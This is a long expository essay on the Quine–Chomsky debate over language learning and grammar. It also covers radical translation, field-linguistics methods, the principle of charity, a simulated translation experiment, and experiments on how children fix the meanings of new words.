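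Chomsky objected that people learn a language by acquiring principles that determine the form and meaning of indefinitely many sentences, not by learning the sentences themselves. Quine replied that he had never supposed otherwise. He had described two ways of learning sentences, direct conditioning and analogical substitution, and had added that these were only a beginning. In analogical substitution, a child who can say "My foot hurts" and knows the word "hand" produces "My hand hurts".

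Chomsky had partly anticipated this answer. In a note, he observed that Quine also wrote of children "abstracting" and "assembling" the parts of sentences. If that meant something beyond analogy, Chomsky thought, the account would be empty until Quine specified its innate basis. The demand was fair because analogy often misleads. "John is easy to please" closely resembles "John is eager to please", but while the first can become "It is easy to please John", the second cannot become "It is eager to please John" without changing its meaning. A child who makes only the correct change must be sensitive to something besides where the two adjectives occur, and Quine did not say what that was.

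Chomsky also suspected that quality space was limited to simple physical dimensions such as hue and brightness. Concepts like "house" and "knife" seem to depend on function, and he cited the philosopher Philippa Foot's observation that something could look exactly like a knife without being one. Quine replied that he had imposed no dimensions in advance. A quality space arranges stimulations of every kind, and if function unites the ones that prompt assent to "knife", the experimenter can discover that. The stimulations would have to last long enough to include someone using the object, since until then a perfect lookalike affects the senses just as a knife does.

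This answers the charge of narrowness, but if any kind of similarity may count, "quality space" means little more than whatever makes a child generalise as it does. The child then undeniably has one, but this tells us little about how children learn grammar. King reads Quine as claiming only that a quality space is necessary for learning, not that it is sufficient for learning a language. On that reading, Quine and Chomsky did not disagree about quality space itself.

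Chomsky also worried about experiments on concepts. Psychologists often invent a concept by combining elementary physical properties, then test whether an animal can learn it. A human subject understands what the experiment is about and can bring familiar concepts to it. An ape may fail only because the invented concept does not match the concepts it naturally forms, so a conditioning test can underestimate what an animal is able to learn. Chomsky thought this might explain some reported differences between apes and humans.

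### Dispositions and the probability of a sentence

Quine defined a language as a complex of dispositions to verbal behaviour. Chomsky assumed that such a complex would be a set of probabilities for utterances in various circumstances, and he called the probability of a sentence "an entirely useless" notion. He said the probability of his uttering any particular English sentence was indistinguishable from that of his uttering a particular Japanese one. Both probabilities are practically zero, even though he spoke English.

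Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, complained that Chomsky had left out the circumstances in which a disposition shows itself. He argued that solubility would also be a useless notion if it meant the probability that a lump of sugar dissolves, with no mention of water. For language, Quine's circumstance was the linguist's query, to which a speaker may assent, dissent, hesitate or react with bewilderment. English speakers' responses to English sentences show regularities that their responses to Japanese sentences lack.

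That defends dispositions as evidence, but it does not show that knowing a language consists in having them. Many English speakers at first reject "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" because they lose track of which animal did what. With time and a pencil, they can work out that it follows the same rule as "The rat the cat bit died". Chomsky calls a speaker's underlying knowledge competence and its use in real conditions performance. Immediate reactions reflect memory and attention as well as grammar. Chomsky also pointed out that theorists construct a set of dispositions from evidence, just as they construct a grammar. He saw no reason to stop at the dispositions, which had no known properties of interest.

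### Quine's welcome to innate mechanisms

In his 1968 reply, Quine welcomed any innate mechanisms for language, "however elaborate", that Chomsky could make "intelligible and plausible". He called innate mechanism "the heart and sinew of behavior". So he did not object in principle even to mechanisms specific to language. He doubted that Chomsky had described any clearly enough, and referred readers to a paper by his Harvard colleague Hilary Putnam.

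Putnam (1967), in *The ‘Innateness Hypothesis’ and Explanatory Models in Linguistics*, took Chomsky to hold that children are born with a class of possible grammars and a function for choosing among them. Putnam accepted a good deal of innateness because he found it hard to explain otherwise why infants babble spontaneously, but he denied that this supported built-in grammars. He suggested that languages might resemble one another because they have a common ancestor, or because certain features would be natural in any efficient system of communication. Children might learn their language through general learning strategies, helped by the enormous amount of time they spend on it. He argued that calling the ability innate only postpones the problem of explaining how learning works.

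Chomsky answered at length in the expanded edition of *Language and Mind*. He argued that a common ancestor of languages does not help a child who knows nothing of their history and has to work out a grammar from what people say today. He also argued that Putnam had not specified any general learning strategies that would be sufficient. The blog post *Pull on Putnam* (2016) judges that Chomsky demolished these criticisms. His reply about the common ancestor is convincing, but on learning strategies each man could fairly complain that the other had not described a mechanism in enough detail.

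The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden wrote that Quine had challenged Chomsky to present universal grammar, Chomsky's name for the innate basis of language, in full, and that Chomsky still could not do so twenty years later. In *Symposium on Margaret Boden, Mind as Machine*, Chomsky replied that nobody in the sciences meets such a challenge. He added that if the capacity for language turned out to be a combination of mechanisms that evolved for more general purposes, that combination would be the language acquisition device. This makes the existence of such a device very hard to deny, but it also brings the claim close to what Ramsey and Stich called minimal nativism, which Quine had accepted from the start.

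### The Danish schoolboys

By 1970 Quine had moved the dispute to whether a speaker uses one particular grammar when another would generate exactly the same sentences. He imagined two schools in Denmark. Boys at one learn English from an old-fashioned grammar modelled on Latin, and boys at the other from a streamlined grammar by the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. Quine stipulated that the two grammars are extensionally equivalent, meaning that they allow exactly the same English sentences, though he admitted that the real ones are not. The boys from both schools end up sounding alike.

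In Quine's terms, behaviour fits a rule if the rule accurately describes it. A rule guides behaviour only if the person knows the rule, can state it, and acts partly because of it.

| Speakers | Latin-style grammar | Jespersen's grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Boys at the first school | fits and guides | fits |
| Boys at the second school | fits | fits and guides |
| Native English speakers | fits | fits |

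Falling stones fit the law of falling bodies in the same sense, and nobody thinks the law guides them. Chomsky and his followers proposed a relation between merely fitting a rule and knowingly following it. They held that one set of rules guides native speakers even though the speakers cannot state it. On this view, two grammars could generate the same sentences and only one of them be right.

Quine agreed that speakers cannot have learned every sentence separately and must have some unconscious habit of building sentences in a tree-like way, with smaller phrases inside larger ones. But this doesn't show that they favour one set of rules over an extensionally equivalent one, which generates the same sentences. If any rival grammar would be hopelessly complicated, Quine said, a linguist can choose the simplest grammar that generates the right sentences, as linguists always had. Chomsky's claim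 adds something only if there are rivals of comparable simplicity, and then linguists need evidence to choose between them.

### Finding the constituents of "ABC"

Quine illustrated the problem with a simple example. One grammar divides a sentence "ABC" into "AB" and "C", and an extensionally equivalent grammar divides it into "A" and "BC". He asked what would show that one division is right.

For example, two different grammars can describe a language with three nouns, "dogs", "cats" and "wolves", and two verbs, "chase" and "fear". In the first, the opening noun and the verb form a phrase, as in "[dogs chase] cats". In the second, the verb and the noun after it form a verb phrase, as in "dogs [chase cats]". Both grammars generate the same 18 sentences (3 × 2 × 3), so asking speakers which sentences are acceptable could never distinguish them.

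Asking speakers for the real constituents does not help either. Quine pointed out that linguists are looking for a test because they do not know what "real constituents" means, so they could not interpret the answers. He saw the same problem in the work of the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who asked people whether one sound was twice as loud as another and found a regular relation between their answers and the physical volume. The regularity might reflect how people experience sounds, how they use the words "twice as loud", or both.

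Quine did allow other dispositions to count as evidence, such as speakers' readiness to make or accept some transformations of a sentence, or some inferences from it, but not others. For example, English speakers infer from "Dogs chase cats, and wolves do so too" that wolves chase cats, so "do so" stands in for "chase cats". English has no comparable expression that stands in for "dogs chase". This difference favours the second grammar. Yet people also accept "Dogs chase, and wolves fear, cats", in which "dogs chase" looks like a unit. A linguist must weigh both facts, and could add special rules to either grammar to accommodate them. The extended grammars might then be extensionally equivalent again, leaving the linguist to choose between them by simplicity.

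### Chomsky's wider evidence

Chomsky answered that linguists need not limit themselves to judgements about which sentences are well formed. He saw a grammar as a hypothesis about a speaker's mind, to which any fact about that mind may be relevant. If listeners made more mistakes when an interruption fell inside "chase cats" than when it fell inside "dogs chase", that would support the second grammar. So would a pattern of children's errors that only it predicts. No such result would be conclusive, but King reports that Chomsky (1975) repeated his complaint that Quine held linguistics to a stricter standard than physics.

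The example of the schoolboys supports Chomsky here. The boys sound alike, but we can find out which grammar guides a boy by asking him to recite his rules. So two grammars can generate the same sentences while the people who use them differ in other observable ways. The differences would be subtler for native speakers, but Quine gave no reason to rule them out. He even said that an inquiry might convince him that speakers have one grammar implicitly in mind, and that this would depend partly on clearer criteria. He wanted those criteria first, while Chomsky was content to work them out as the theory developed.

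Chomsky also thought that facts about one language could help decide between grammars of another. Children of any ancestry learn the language spoken around them, so they presumably share an innate mechanism. If a mechanism that would lead children to the first grammar of English could never allow them to learn Japanese, then Japanese is evidence that English speakers use the second grammar.

Quine distrusted comparisons of this kind. Suppose a linguist reports that every known language has subjects and predicates. The linguist has translated all those languages into English, and may have given those labels to whatever matched English subjects and predicates. If so, the report shows only that basic English can be translated into those languages. Linguists would need a behavioural test for subjects that did not rely on translation.

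Stich (1978), in *Empiricism, Innateness, and Linguistic Universals*, found Chomsky's case that empiricist learning mechanisms cannot account for language very persuasive, since even a rational scientist with only the child's data could not tell which of many grammars was correct. But he argued that this does not show that all human languages share interesting features. The innate mechanism might be a set of rules for producing grammars, and such a set can produce grammars with nothing significant in common. Stich constructed an example by joining 17 arbitrarily different sets of rules under a new first rule that allows a choice among them. If children's innate mechanism were anything like this, linguists might learn very little about English from facts about Japanese. Evidence from other languages is useful only to the extent that the mechanism is more unified, which linguists have to establish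 by studying languages.

Philosophers still disagree about whether Chomsky answered Quine's criticism. King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, rejects the usual view that he did, and recommends a third approach from the philosopher Michael Devitt. Devitt separates the rules that describe the structure of a language's sentences from the rules that speakers' minds follow in producing and understanding them. A grammar can then be true of the sentences even if speakers' minds don't follow its rules. This protects much of linguistics from Quine's criticism, but only by giving up Chomsky's claim that a grammar as such describes the speaker's mind.

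### The same problem for the child

Quine raised extensional equivalence as a problem for linguists. In 2021 the philosopher Georges Rey argued that it also creates a little-noticed problem about children, which he called superficialism regarding the data available to the child. A child observes only the surface of language, meaning which strings of words people utter and in what circumstances. Extensionally equivalent grammars permit exactly the same strings. If the circumstances do not distinguish them either, even a child who heard every sentence of English would have no evidence for one grammar over the other, and no statistical method could extract any.

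If children nevertheless end up with one particular grammar, something in them must have selected it. Rey concludes that this favours "quasi-brute process" nativism, the view that experience helps to produce the child's grammar but isn't sufficient evidence for it. He thinks this view is less like the traditional rationalism of Descartes and Leibniz than Chomsky first suggested, and closer to what Chomsky and others have had in mind since the 1970s.

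An empiricist can accept much of this. The selecting bias might be a general preference for simple or easily processed rules, not one specific to language. The argument also assumes that all children arrive at the same grammar. Quine had asked whether native speakers even share the same unconscious rules. Neighbours whose grammars differed in the way the two schools' grammars do could talk to each other all their lives without noticing.

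## What do field linguists assume, and can better questions do without it?

Some linguists have started work on a language with no interpreter and no language in common with its speakers, and have produced a grammar. Quine did not object to their work. When the philosopher Erik Stenius suggested that the linguist in *Word and Object* should learn the language from within instead of translating it into English, Quine replied that he was embarrassed that Stenius seemed to be reading the chapter as instructions for field linguists. Fieldwork still bears on Quine's argument, because it shows what linguists assume when they have to get results, and which of those assumptions a better question could replace.

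### Twenty minutes with an unknown language

In monolingual fieldwork, the linguist and the speaker communicate only in the language under study. Kenneth Pike, an American linguist who trained missionaries to translate the Bible, used to demonstrate the method on stage. Thomas (2020), in *The monolingual approach in American linguistic fieldwork*, describes a videotaped performance from 1977. Pike did not know what language the other man would speak. He greeted him in Mixtec, a Mexican language the man did not know, and wrote down the reply as "Hi". Then he picked up something from a table of rocks, leaves, sticks and fruit, and asked in Mixtec what was presumably "What is this called?" After a few minutes he dropped the Mixtec and held things up with an expectant gesture. He went on to colours, numbers and possessives, and mimed actions to get sentences such as "The stick falls" and "I hit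 you". After 20 minutes he summarised the sounds and basic syntax of the language, which turned out to be Javanese.

When Pike held up a rock, he assumed that the speaker understood this as a request for a name, and that the rock was the obvious thing to name. The speaker could have given the word for "grey" or "heavy" instead. The assumption was safer than it seems, because the speaker also knew English and presumably understood what kind of demonstration he was in.

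To learn adjectives and numbers, a linguist can show two things that differ in one respect, such as one stick and then two, and look for the part of the utterance that changes. This works only if the speaker describes the difference the linguist has in mind. A large leaf and a small one, for example, may come from different trees with different names. The linguist must also decide which differences between utterances matter. Daniel Everett (2004), in *Coherent Fieldwork*, reports that speakers of Pirahã, an Amazonian language, can pronounce their word for "head" as *papapaí* or *kapapaí*, among other ways, so a different consonant does not always make a different word. If the linguist mimes hitting the speaker, the speaker may describe the action from the linguist's viewpoint, "I hit you", or from his own, "You hit me".

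Pike checked his results with the speaker by switching to English. Without a common language, the linguist has to try a word out in a new situation and see how people react, which requires recognising approval. Quine had conceded to Hintikka that identifying signs of assent takes guesswork, but added that he was not advising linguists to rely on yes-or-no questions alone. A linguist who sees a speaker's eyes follow a rabbit as he says "Gavagai" has good evidence of what prompted the remark, and without such clues would not know which stimulations to test. But a linguist who uses this clue assumes that people look at what they are talking about. Pike justified all these assumptions by telling his viewers that it is possible to break into an unknown language because "mankind is one".

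### What longer acquaintance adds

Monolingual fieldworkers continue past 20 minutes. *Enhancing data collection through linguistic competence in a field language* (González Pérez, 2024) reports that guides to the method begin with pointing and miming, then move on to listening to ordinary conversation, trying out variations on what people say, and joining in community life. By then people correct the linguist's mistakes, often more explicitly than parents correct a child's.

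González Pérez worked in this way with speakers of Phola in rural Yunnan, China. On a walk through the fields, he asked what an animal was. Two people gave the word for "grasshopper". A third picked the insect up, pointed out its legs, tail and antennae, and acted out how it jumps. No fieldworker would still wonder whether the word meant "grasshopper part". The demonstration rules out many careless translations, but a translator could still keep "grasshopper part" by reinterpreting "its" and "leg" to fit, in the way Quine described.

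Living with speakers can also show linguists that they have been asking the wrong question. Thomas retells Everett's story of trying many times to elicit the Pirahã words for the left and right hand. On a walk in the jungle, Everett heard one speaker tell another to turn upriver, although there was no river nearby, and realised that the Pirahã do not give directions relative to the body. More careful questions about hands might never have revealed this, because Everett himself had supplied the contrast between left and right.

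Little systematic evidence shows that the monolingual method produces better data. González Pérez gives most weight to a comparison by the linguist Hannah Sarvasy, who found that monolingual sessions in a university class produced more and better data than bilingual ones. The method can distort what it records. Speakers may simplify their language for a learner, and Everett reports that the Pirahã avoid two rare sounds in front of outsiders who do not speak Pirahã. He also found that Pirahã women use one fewer consonant than men. Checking with several speakers, as he does, will reveal a difference between women and men, but not a sound that everyone avoids in the linguist's presence.

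### Why a translation is only a clue

Most fieldworkers who share a language with a speaker use it to ask how to say something. In "On the Methodology of Semantic Fieldwork" (2004), the linguist Lisa Matthewson argued that a translation is "a clue rather than a result". For example, "Mary washed her car", a sentence from Erlewine's (2016) handout for students of field methods, can mean that Mary washed her own car or that she washed her sick friend Sue's. Danish uses *sin* for "her" in the first case and *hendes* in the second. A linguist who asks for a translation without describing the situation may get only one of these words and record it as the Danish for "her".

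A translation can also hide what kind of word the original is. *Meaning and translation in linguistic fieldwork* (2010) describes this problem with words for properties in the West Chadic languages of Africa. These words are verbs for coming to have a property, as if the word translated as "red" meant "become red".

Recordings of spontaneous speech contain only what people happened to say. If nobody in 50 hours of Danish recordings uses *hendes* for Mary's own car, the grammar may forbid it, or the situation may never have come up.

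Matthewson recommended asking for judgements in controlled contexts, a procedure that AnderBois and Henderson (2013) explain in *Linguistically establishing discourse context*. The linguist presents a sentence already known to be grammatical, together with a context, meaning the presumed facts of the world and of the conversation. The speaker then judges whether the sentence is true, or appropriate, in that context. Quine's linguist also asked for assent in different situations, but had to wait for those situations to occur. In the Danish case, the linguist would keep the sentence with *sin* and change only the owner of the car. If speakers accept the sentence when the car is Mary's and reject it when it is Sue's, their judgements provide evidence missing from both the translation and the recordings.

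Linguists usually describe the context in words, so they need a shared language or a good command of the speaker's. The linguist Edward Sapir found a way round this in 1915 while working with a man known as Ishi, apparently the last speaker of Southern Yana. When Ishi said "sista" in English, he could mean either "sister" or "brother". Sapir laid out paper clips as a family tree, with one colour for males and another for females, and used it to elicit the Yana words for relatives.

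Judgements are also hard to interpret. As Erlewine notes, Matthewson distinguished judgements of truth, of grammaticality and of felicity (whether the sentence suits the occasion), and a plain "no" may reflect any of the three. Linguists who compare judgements across languages must also assume that speakers will accept sentences with the same meaning in the same contexts. *Reasoning about equivalence in semantic fieldwork* (2014) treats this as a useful hypothesis that is not always safe, because languages differ in what is possible and practical to say. For example, English speakers often reject "Some of the students passed" when all of them did, because the speaker could easily have said "all". Speakers of a language with no short word for "all" might accept its counterpart of "some" in the same situation, even if the two words mean the same.

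### Charity in Quine and Davidson

Linguists cannot test every contrast, and they dismiss most strange translations without testing them. In doing so they follow the principle of charity, which says roughly that we should interpret people as holding reasonable beliefs unless we have grounds not to. Quine advised translators to match sentences that speakers find obvious with English sentences that are also obvious, and insisted that they never translate a truth of logic into a falsehood. He called this last rule a convention, because a translator could break it and still fit everything the speakers are disposed to say. He thought it a wise convention, since translators who assume that foreigners' minds work much like their own will usually make better progress with the language.

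At some point the linguist stops complicating the translation manual out of charity and decides that a speaker has said something false. Quine thought that this involves a psychological guess about whether people could have learned a language with the odd rule that would make the statement true, or whether this speaker more likely saw badly or believed a false rumour.

Davidson gave charity a larger role. He started with the sentences that a speaker holds true and tried to work out both what they mean and what the speaker believes. But a change in one can make up for a change in the other. If someone says "Gavagai" at the sight of a hare, the word may cover hares as well as rabbits, or it may cover only rabbits and the speaker is mistaken. Davidson therefore looked for an interpretation that makes the speaker consistent and, in our view, mostly right. He considered this necessary because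 he thought we could not make sense of a creature as having beliefs if most of them were false.

In *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, McGinn (1986) objected that if interpretation had to be charitable, traditional sceptical worries about the external world and other minds would not arise, which he considered absurd. But Davidson willingly concluded that massive error is impossible, so the objection works only against someone who thinks scepticism should be taken seriously.

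### Lewis's six constraints

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his brain and his past, but nothing about his mind or language. He asked how the physical facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. He used the imagined investigator only to dramatise this question, not to ask how anyone could find out the answer. He proposed six constraints on the answer, which are easier to follow in a simple case where a fieldworker holds up a rock and Karl says a word.

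| Constraint | What it requires | Karl and the rock |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and wants what he ought to, given the life he has had | He can see the rock, so he believes it is there |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does | He wants to help the fieldworker, so he speaks |
| Truthfulness | He and the people he talks to try to speak truly, and expect this of each other | He would not want to call something a rock if it were not one |
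| Generativity | A finite and preferably simple set of rules gives his sentences their meanings | The word contributes the same thing to "The rock fell" |
| Manifestation | What he is disposed to say normally expresses what he believes | He would say that it is a rock |
| Triangle | His beliefs are the same whether he states them in his language or we state them in ours | If his sentence means "That is a rock", he believes both equally strongly |

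Lewis required some common method of learning from experience that would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. Karl need not agree with us, because he may have had evidence that would have misled anyone. In the terms used here, the interpreter and the speaker must have similar inductive biases, but not identical ones, because training affects how people generalise and Karl may never have learned to avoid hasty conclusions. Lewis also thought that he might have missed some constraints. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he wrote that he had stated the problem too individualistically, as if Karl were the only creature of his kind.

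### Evidence, method or part of what meaning is?

Karl's remark about the rock is evidence about him in a way that the constraints are not. Experience suggests that people have broadly similar beliefs and desires, but that experience comes from people we have already interpreted, presumably with some charity.

Quine treated charity as a method, and so did Henderson (1987) in *The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality*. Henderson saw it as a special case of the broader rule that translators should attribute beliefs and practices they can explain. He thought that the two rules lead to the same choices early in an investigation. Later, the broader rule lets a translator attribute an irrational belief to people if there is a good explanation of how they came to hold it.

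Lewis thought the constraints came close to defining belief, desire and meaning. A system of beliefs, desires and meanings counts as Karl's only if it more or less satisfies the constraints. The claim that nearly every human being has such a system is therefore empirical, though Lewis thought we all take it for granted.

Lewis's account bears on the dispute between Quine and Evans over simplicity. For Lewis, simplicity is part of what makes an assignment of meanings correct, so the rabbit-part translation's need for a special rule for adjectives counts against its being correct. The constraints may still allow two equally correct interpretations, and Lewis held that Karl's meaning would then be indeterminate to that extent.

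Fieldworkers don't need to know whether charity is only a method or part of what belief is. They can treat it as an assumption that is probably right and abandon it when it fails. The answer would matter for a creature that generalises very differently from us, which may have beliefs that our method prevents us from discovering if charity is only a method, but may have no beliefs if charity is part of what belief is.

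### An experiment with a known dictionary

Fieldworkers cannot look up the right translation to see how well their questions worked. Cordella and Cappelli (2026) solved this problem in *Intercepting the Kangaroo* by inventing the language. They call a wrong translation that goes unnoticed a "kangaroo", after an apocryphal story in which Captain Cook's expedition recorded a speaker's answer without knowing what question he thought he was answering.

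Their world has 32 scenes, which combine two shapes, two colours, fast or no motion, and one to four objects. The invented language has six words. Four combine colour with motion (*zumu*, for example, means "red and fast"), and the other two mean "even" and "odd". The learner is a scripted program. For each scene it records which words the speaker uses, and it records the number of objects only as odd or even. It assumes that a word stands for one feature or for two features together, which gives 32 hypotheses (8 single features and 24 pairs). After each scene the program drops every hypothesis that wrongly predicted whether the speaker would use the word. It accepts a translation only after a series of correct predictions, recorded in advance, and at least one pair of scenes in which changing a single feature made the word appear or disappear.

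The program can pick the scenes for its predictions at random or actively. When it chooses actively, its first priority is the scene that divides the remaining hypotheses most evenly. Suppose that *zumu* could still mean "red and fast" or "red and triangular". A fast red circle would separate the two hypotheses, but a fast red triangle would not, because both predict the word for it.

Over 50 runs of each kind, random questioning left an average of 0.24 wrong translations per run and active questioning left none. Active questioning also left slightly more words unresolved. The program got an average of 4.06 of the six words right with active questioning, against 4.18 with random questioning, but a second round on the unresolved words raised the active average to 4.72. The speaker in all these runs was another program, which applied the dictionary perfectly. In ten further runs with active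 questioning and the second round, the speaker was the language model GPT-4o-mini, with the dictionary in its instructions, and the results were the same as with the simulated speaker.

So better questions prevent mistakes. But the average run without a second round took about 54 exchanges, and a learner that looked at each of the 32 scenes once would have known exactly when every word applies. Cordella and Cappelli acknowledge that small worlds may make learners of this type look more capable than they are.

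They also removed the eight scenes that could separate "red and fast" from "red and triangular". A simpler statistical learner, which had to give a single answer, chose "red and triangular" in all 50 runs. The two hypotheses are equally simple, so this reflects a fixed tie-breaking rule that happened to favour the wrong one. The full program accepted a translation of *zumu* in only nine runs, each time listing both meanings, and gave no answer in the other 41. Cordella and Cappelli call those nine results "underdetermined", meaning that the program has accepted a translation but several hypotheses remain, including the true one. They connect this with Quine, but it is not indeterminacy in his sense, because they wrote the dictionary and had defined *zumu* as "red and fast".

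The program made no errors in this test, but it could make one only by striking the true meaning off its list, which never happens with a perfectly reliable speaker. Cordella and Cappelli then repeated the main experiment, with all the scenes available, but with a speaker whose words sometimes appeared or disappeared by mistake. The program still made no errors when this happened to each word 2 per cent of the time. At 10 per cent, it made five errors in 50 runs and got an average of only 1.16 of the six words right per run.

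The program's largest assumption is its list of hypotheses. It distinguishes 16 kinds of scene, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules for when a word applies, and it rules out all but 32 before asking anything. Cordella and Cappelli added two words whose meanings were not on the list. One meant that there were more objects than in the previous scene, and the other applied to an odd number of triangles or an even number of circles. The program learned neither word in any of 30 runs. With a hand-written list of 537 hypotheses, it learned both every time. It learned these words 18 per cent of the time when Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed new rules for it to test, and 72 per cent of the time when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did.

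With these two words, the program could detect that something was wrong because it could run out of hypotheses. But it would miss the error if a word's meaning agreed with one on its list in every scene. If *zumu* had meant "undetached part of a fast red thing", the program would have translated it as "red and fast" and passed all its own tests.

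## How do children settle what a new word refers to?

A child learning a first language has no earlier language to base guesses on, yet Snedeker, Brent and Gleitman (2001) estimate that even an ordinary child acquires about 10,000 words in the first five years. When an adult holds up a mug and says "mug", the word could mean the mug, its handle, its colour, the china, the coffee or the act of drinking. Children seldom act as if they were considering most of these meanings. Psychologists have tried to find out which meanings children leave out, and whether they do so from birth or learn to.

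### Four proposed biases

Imai (1997), in *Origins of word-learning principles*, lists four biases that psychologists have proposed. Each removes different rivals.

| Bias | What the child assumes | Meanings it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole object | A new word names a whole object | "Mug" as the handle, the colour or the china |
| Same kind | The word also covers other things of that kind | "Mug" as a name for this one mug, or for mugs and the coffee that goes with them |
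| Shape | Things with the same name have the same shape | "Mug" as anything blue, or anything made of china |
| Mutual exclusivity | Each thing has only one name | "Handle" as another word for the mug |

All four biases lead to wrong answers for some words. A proper name applies to one individual, "milk" does not name an object with a shape, and a dog can be called both "dog" and "animal". So children must also learn when to drop a bias, and they can sometimes tell from the grammar. In a 1974 experiment by Katz, Baker and Macnamara, 17-month-old girls who heard a doll called "Dax" kept the name for that doll, while girls who heard it called "a dax" extended the word to similar dolls.

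### Objects and stuff

Quine gave grammar a much larger role. English speakers count mugs but not milk, and they call any portion of milk "milk" but do not call part of a mug "a mug". Quine thought that a child's first words make no such distinctions. The child would associate "Mama", "water" and "book" each with a recurring portion of experience, and would come to separate countable objects from stuff only by mastering plurals, number words and expressions like "a" and "another".

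Soja, Carey and Spelke (1991), in *Ontological categories guide young children's inductions of word meaning*, tested this on 24 children aged 22 to 27 months, most of whom had little command of that grammar. On an object trial, the experimenter might show a T-shaped copper pipe fitting and call it "my blicket". The child was then asked to find the blicket, and chose between a T-shaped fitting in white plastic and a few pieces of copper. On a substance trial, the experimenter might show a heap of hair gel and call it "my stad". The child then chose between several small heaps of the same gel and a single heap of hand cream.

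The children mostly chose by shape and number for objects and by material for substances, which a child relying on the same visible features every time would not do. But the objects had complicated shapes and the substances lay in plain heaps, so shape may have been more noticeable on the object trials. Soja and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with simple objects, such as pyramids and half eggs, and with most of the substances in elaborate shapes. They tested 24 more two-year-olds and 24 children of about two and a half. Guessing would give 50 per cent in each cell below.

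| Choices matching the original in shape and number | Two-year-olds | Two-and-a-half-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Object trials | 89% | 91% |
| Substance trials | 32% | 16% |

The two-year-olds did almost exactly as the first group had, although the difference in complexity now ran the other way.

Half the children in each group heard "a blicket" and "some stad" instead of the neutral "my blicket" and "my stad", but this grammatical cue made no reliable difference. Soja and colleagues also recorded the children's speech and scored how well each child distinguished nouns like "mug" from nouns like "milk". Among the two-year-olds, this score was practically unrelated to how sharply they separated objects from substances in the test (correlations of 0.06 and 0.04 in the two experiments). Among the older children, there was a weak correlation of 0.34, which was borderline significant.

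Toddlers' preference for whole things over pieces explains part of the result on object trials, but not all of it. In a third experiment, 12 two-year-olds saw the same pairs without any original or new word, and the experimenter asked which they would like to play with. They chose the whole object 65 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent on the object trials. This control does not show that the word itself mattered, because it removed the original as well as the word.

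### What is left of Quine's view

Soja and colleagues' experiments count strongly against the idea that children don't distinguish objects from substances until they learn the grammar that marks the difference. The researchers separate this idea from a subtler claim, that children without that grammar do not yet think of a mug as one countable thing. A toddler could pass most of the tests with a cruder rule, matching solid things by shape and non-solid things by texture.

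Soja and colleagues' reply draws on an earlier study by Soja, in which the alternative was an intact object of the same material instead of a handful of pieces. In that study, two-and-a-half-year-olds chose the object of the same shape only 73 per cent of the time, against 93 per cent in the comparable group in the later study. They infer that the children in the later study rejected the pieces because pieces are not a whole object. That is plausible, but several pieces also look less like the original than one intact object does, so children comparing overall appearance might show the same difference. A defender of Quine could still describe the children as having a quality space in which shape matters more for solid things.

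These children had also been learning words for a year or more. *Making an Ontology* argues that language learning helps children distinguish kinds of things, partly because the distinctions become sharper as vocabulary grows. Without knowing any of the grammar Quine had in mind, a two-year-old could have noticed that solid things with the same name tend to have similar shapes. Against this, Soja and colleagues cite Spelke's evidence that infants who do not yet talk expect solid objects to hold together and move as connected wholes. They acknowledge that nobody had done comparable research on infants' understanding of liquids and powders.

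### English and Japanese speakers

Japanese grammar does not distinguish nouns like "mug" from nouns like "milk". If children needed that grammatical distinction to tell objects from substances, Japanese children should have trouble doing so. Imai and Gentner (1997), in *A cross-linguistic study of early word meaning*, gave a version of the same task to Japanese- and English-speaking early two-year-olds, late two-year-olds, four-year-olds and adults. They used complex objects such as a lemon juicer, simple objects such as a kidney-shaped piece of wax, and substances arranged in distinctive shapes.

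| What people saw | English speakers extended the word by | Japanese speakers extended the word by |
|---|---|---|
| Complex objects | shape | shape |
| Simple objects | shape | material (adults); shape and material about equally (children) |
| Substances | no clear preference | material |

Even the youngest Japanese children treated complex objects and substances differently, which is hard to reconcile with Quine's view. But the two languages led people to different answers about simple objects, which are easy to regard as either things or lumps of stuff. The English speakers' indifference on the substance trials does not fit easily with Soja and colleagues' finding that American two-year-olds preferred the material for similar shaped piles.

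Imai and Mazuka (2007), in *Language-Relative Construal of Individuation Constrained by Universal Ontology*, repeated the task without new words, asking people only to find "what's the same as this". For simple objects, English-speaking adults chose the same shape 73 per cent of the time and Japanese adults 27 per cent, so the two groups differed even when they were not guessing what a word means. English-speaking four-year-olds now showed no reliable preference for any of the three types.

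This raised the possibility that the Japanese children had only matched whichever feature stood out. Imai and Mazuka therefore let 28 Japanese four-year-olds choose as many items as they liked. A child who did not distinguish objects from substances might accept both the item of the same shape and the item of the same material. Children who had heard a new word accepted both on 4 per cent of trials, compared with 32 per cent for children who had not. Hearing a name seems to make children settle on one interpretation, even when either would be reasonable.

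Grammar does have an effect later. When English-speaking adults heard a simple object named in a form like "a dax", they chose the item with the same shape 79 per cent of the time, but only 15 per cent of the time when they heard the word used as a mass noun, like "milk". Quine was probably wrong that grammar creates the distinction between objects and substances, but it does help people classify doubtful cases.

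### One name for each thing

If an experimenter shows a child a ball and a whisk and asks for "the dax", the child will usually choose the whisk. *The role of developmental change and linguistic experience in the mutual exclusivity effect* (Molly Lewis et al., 2020) combined 146 measurements of this effect from 48 papers. On average, children chose the new object more often than guessing would predict by 1.27 standard deviations, an effect size that few others in experimental psychology match.

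The effect grows quickly with age. For typically developing children choosing between a familiar and a new object, the fitted curve gives an effect of about 0.3 at 18 months, 0.9 at two years and 1.8 at three. In a study by Justin Halberda, 17-month-olds favoured the new object, 16-month-olds had no preference, and 14-month-olds favoured the familiar one.

Experience clearly contributes to the effect's growth with age, though maturation may too. Lewis and colleagues tested 154 two- and three-year-olds and found that vocabulary predicted their choices better than age did. In a further experiment, giving some children more practice with the familiar object's name strengthened the effect. Children who grow up with several languages regularly hear two names for one thing, and their average effect was 0.57, not reliably above zero. That figure comes from 12 measurements, and the difference from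 monolingual children narrowly missed significance once the analysis allowed for age.

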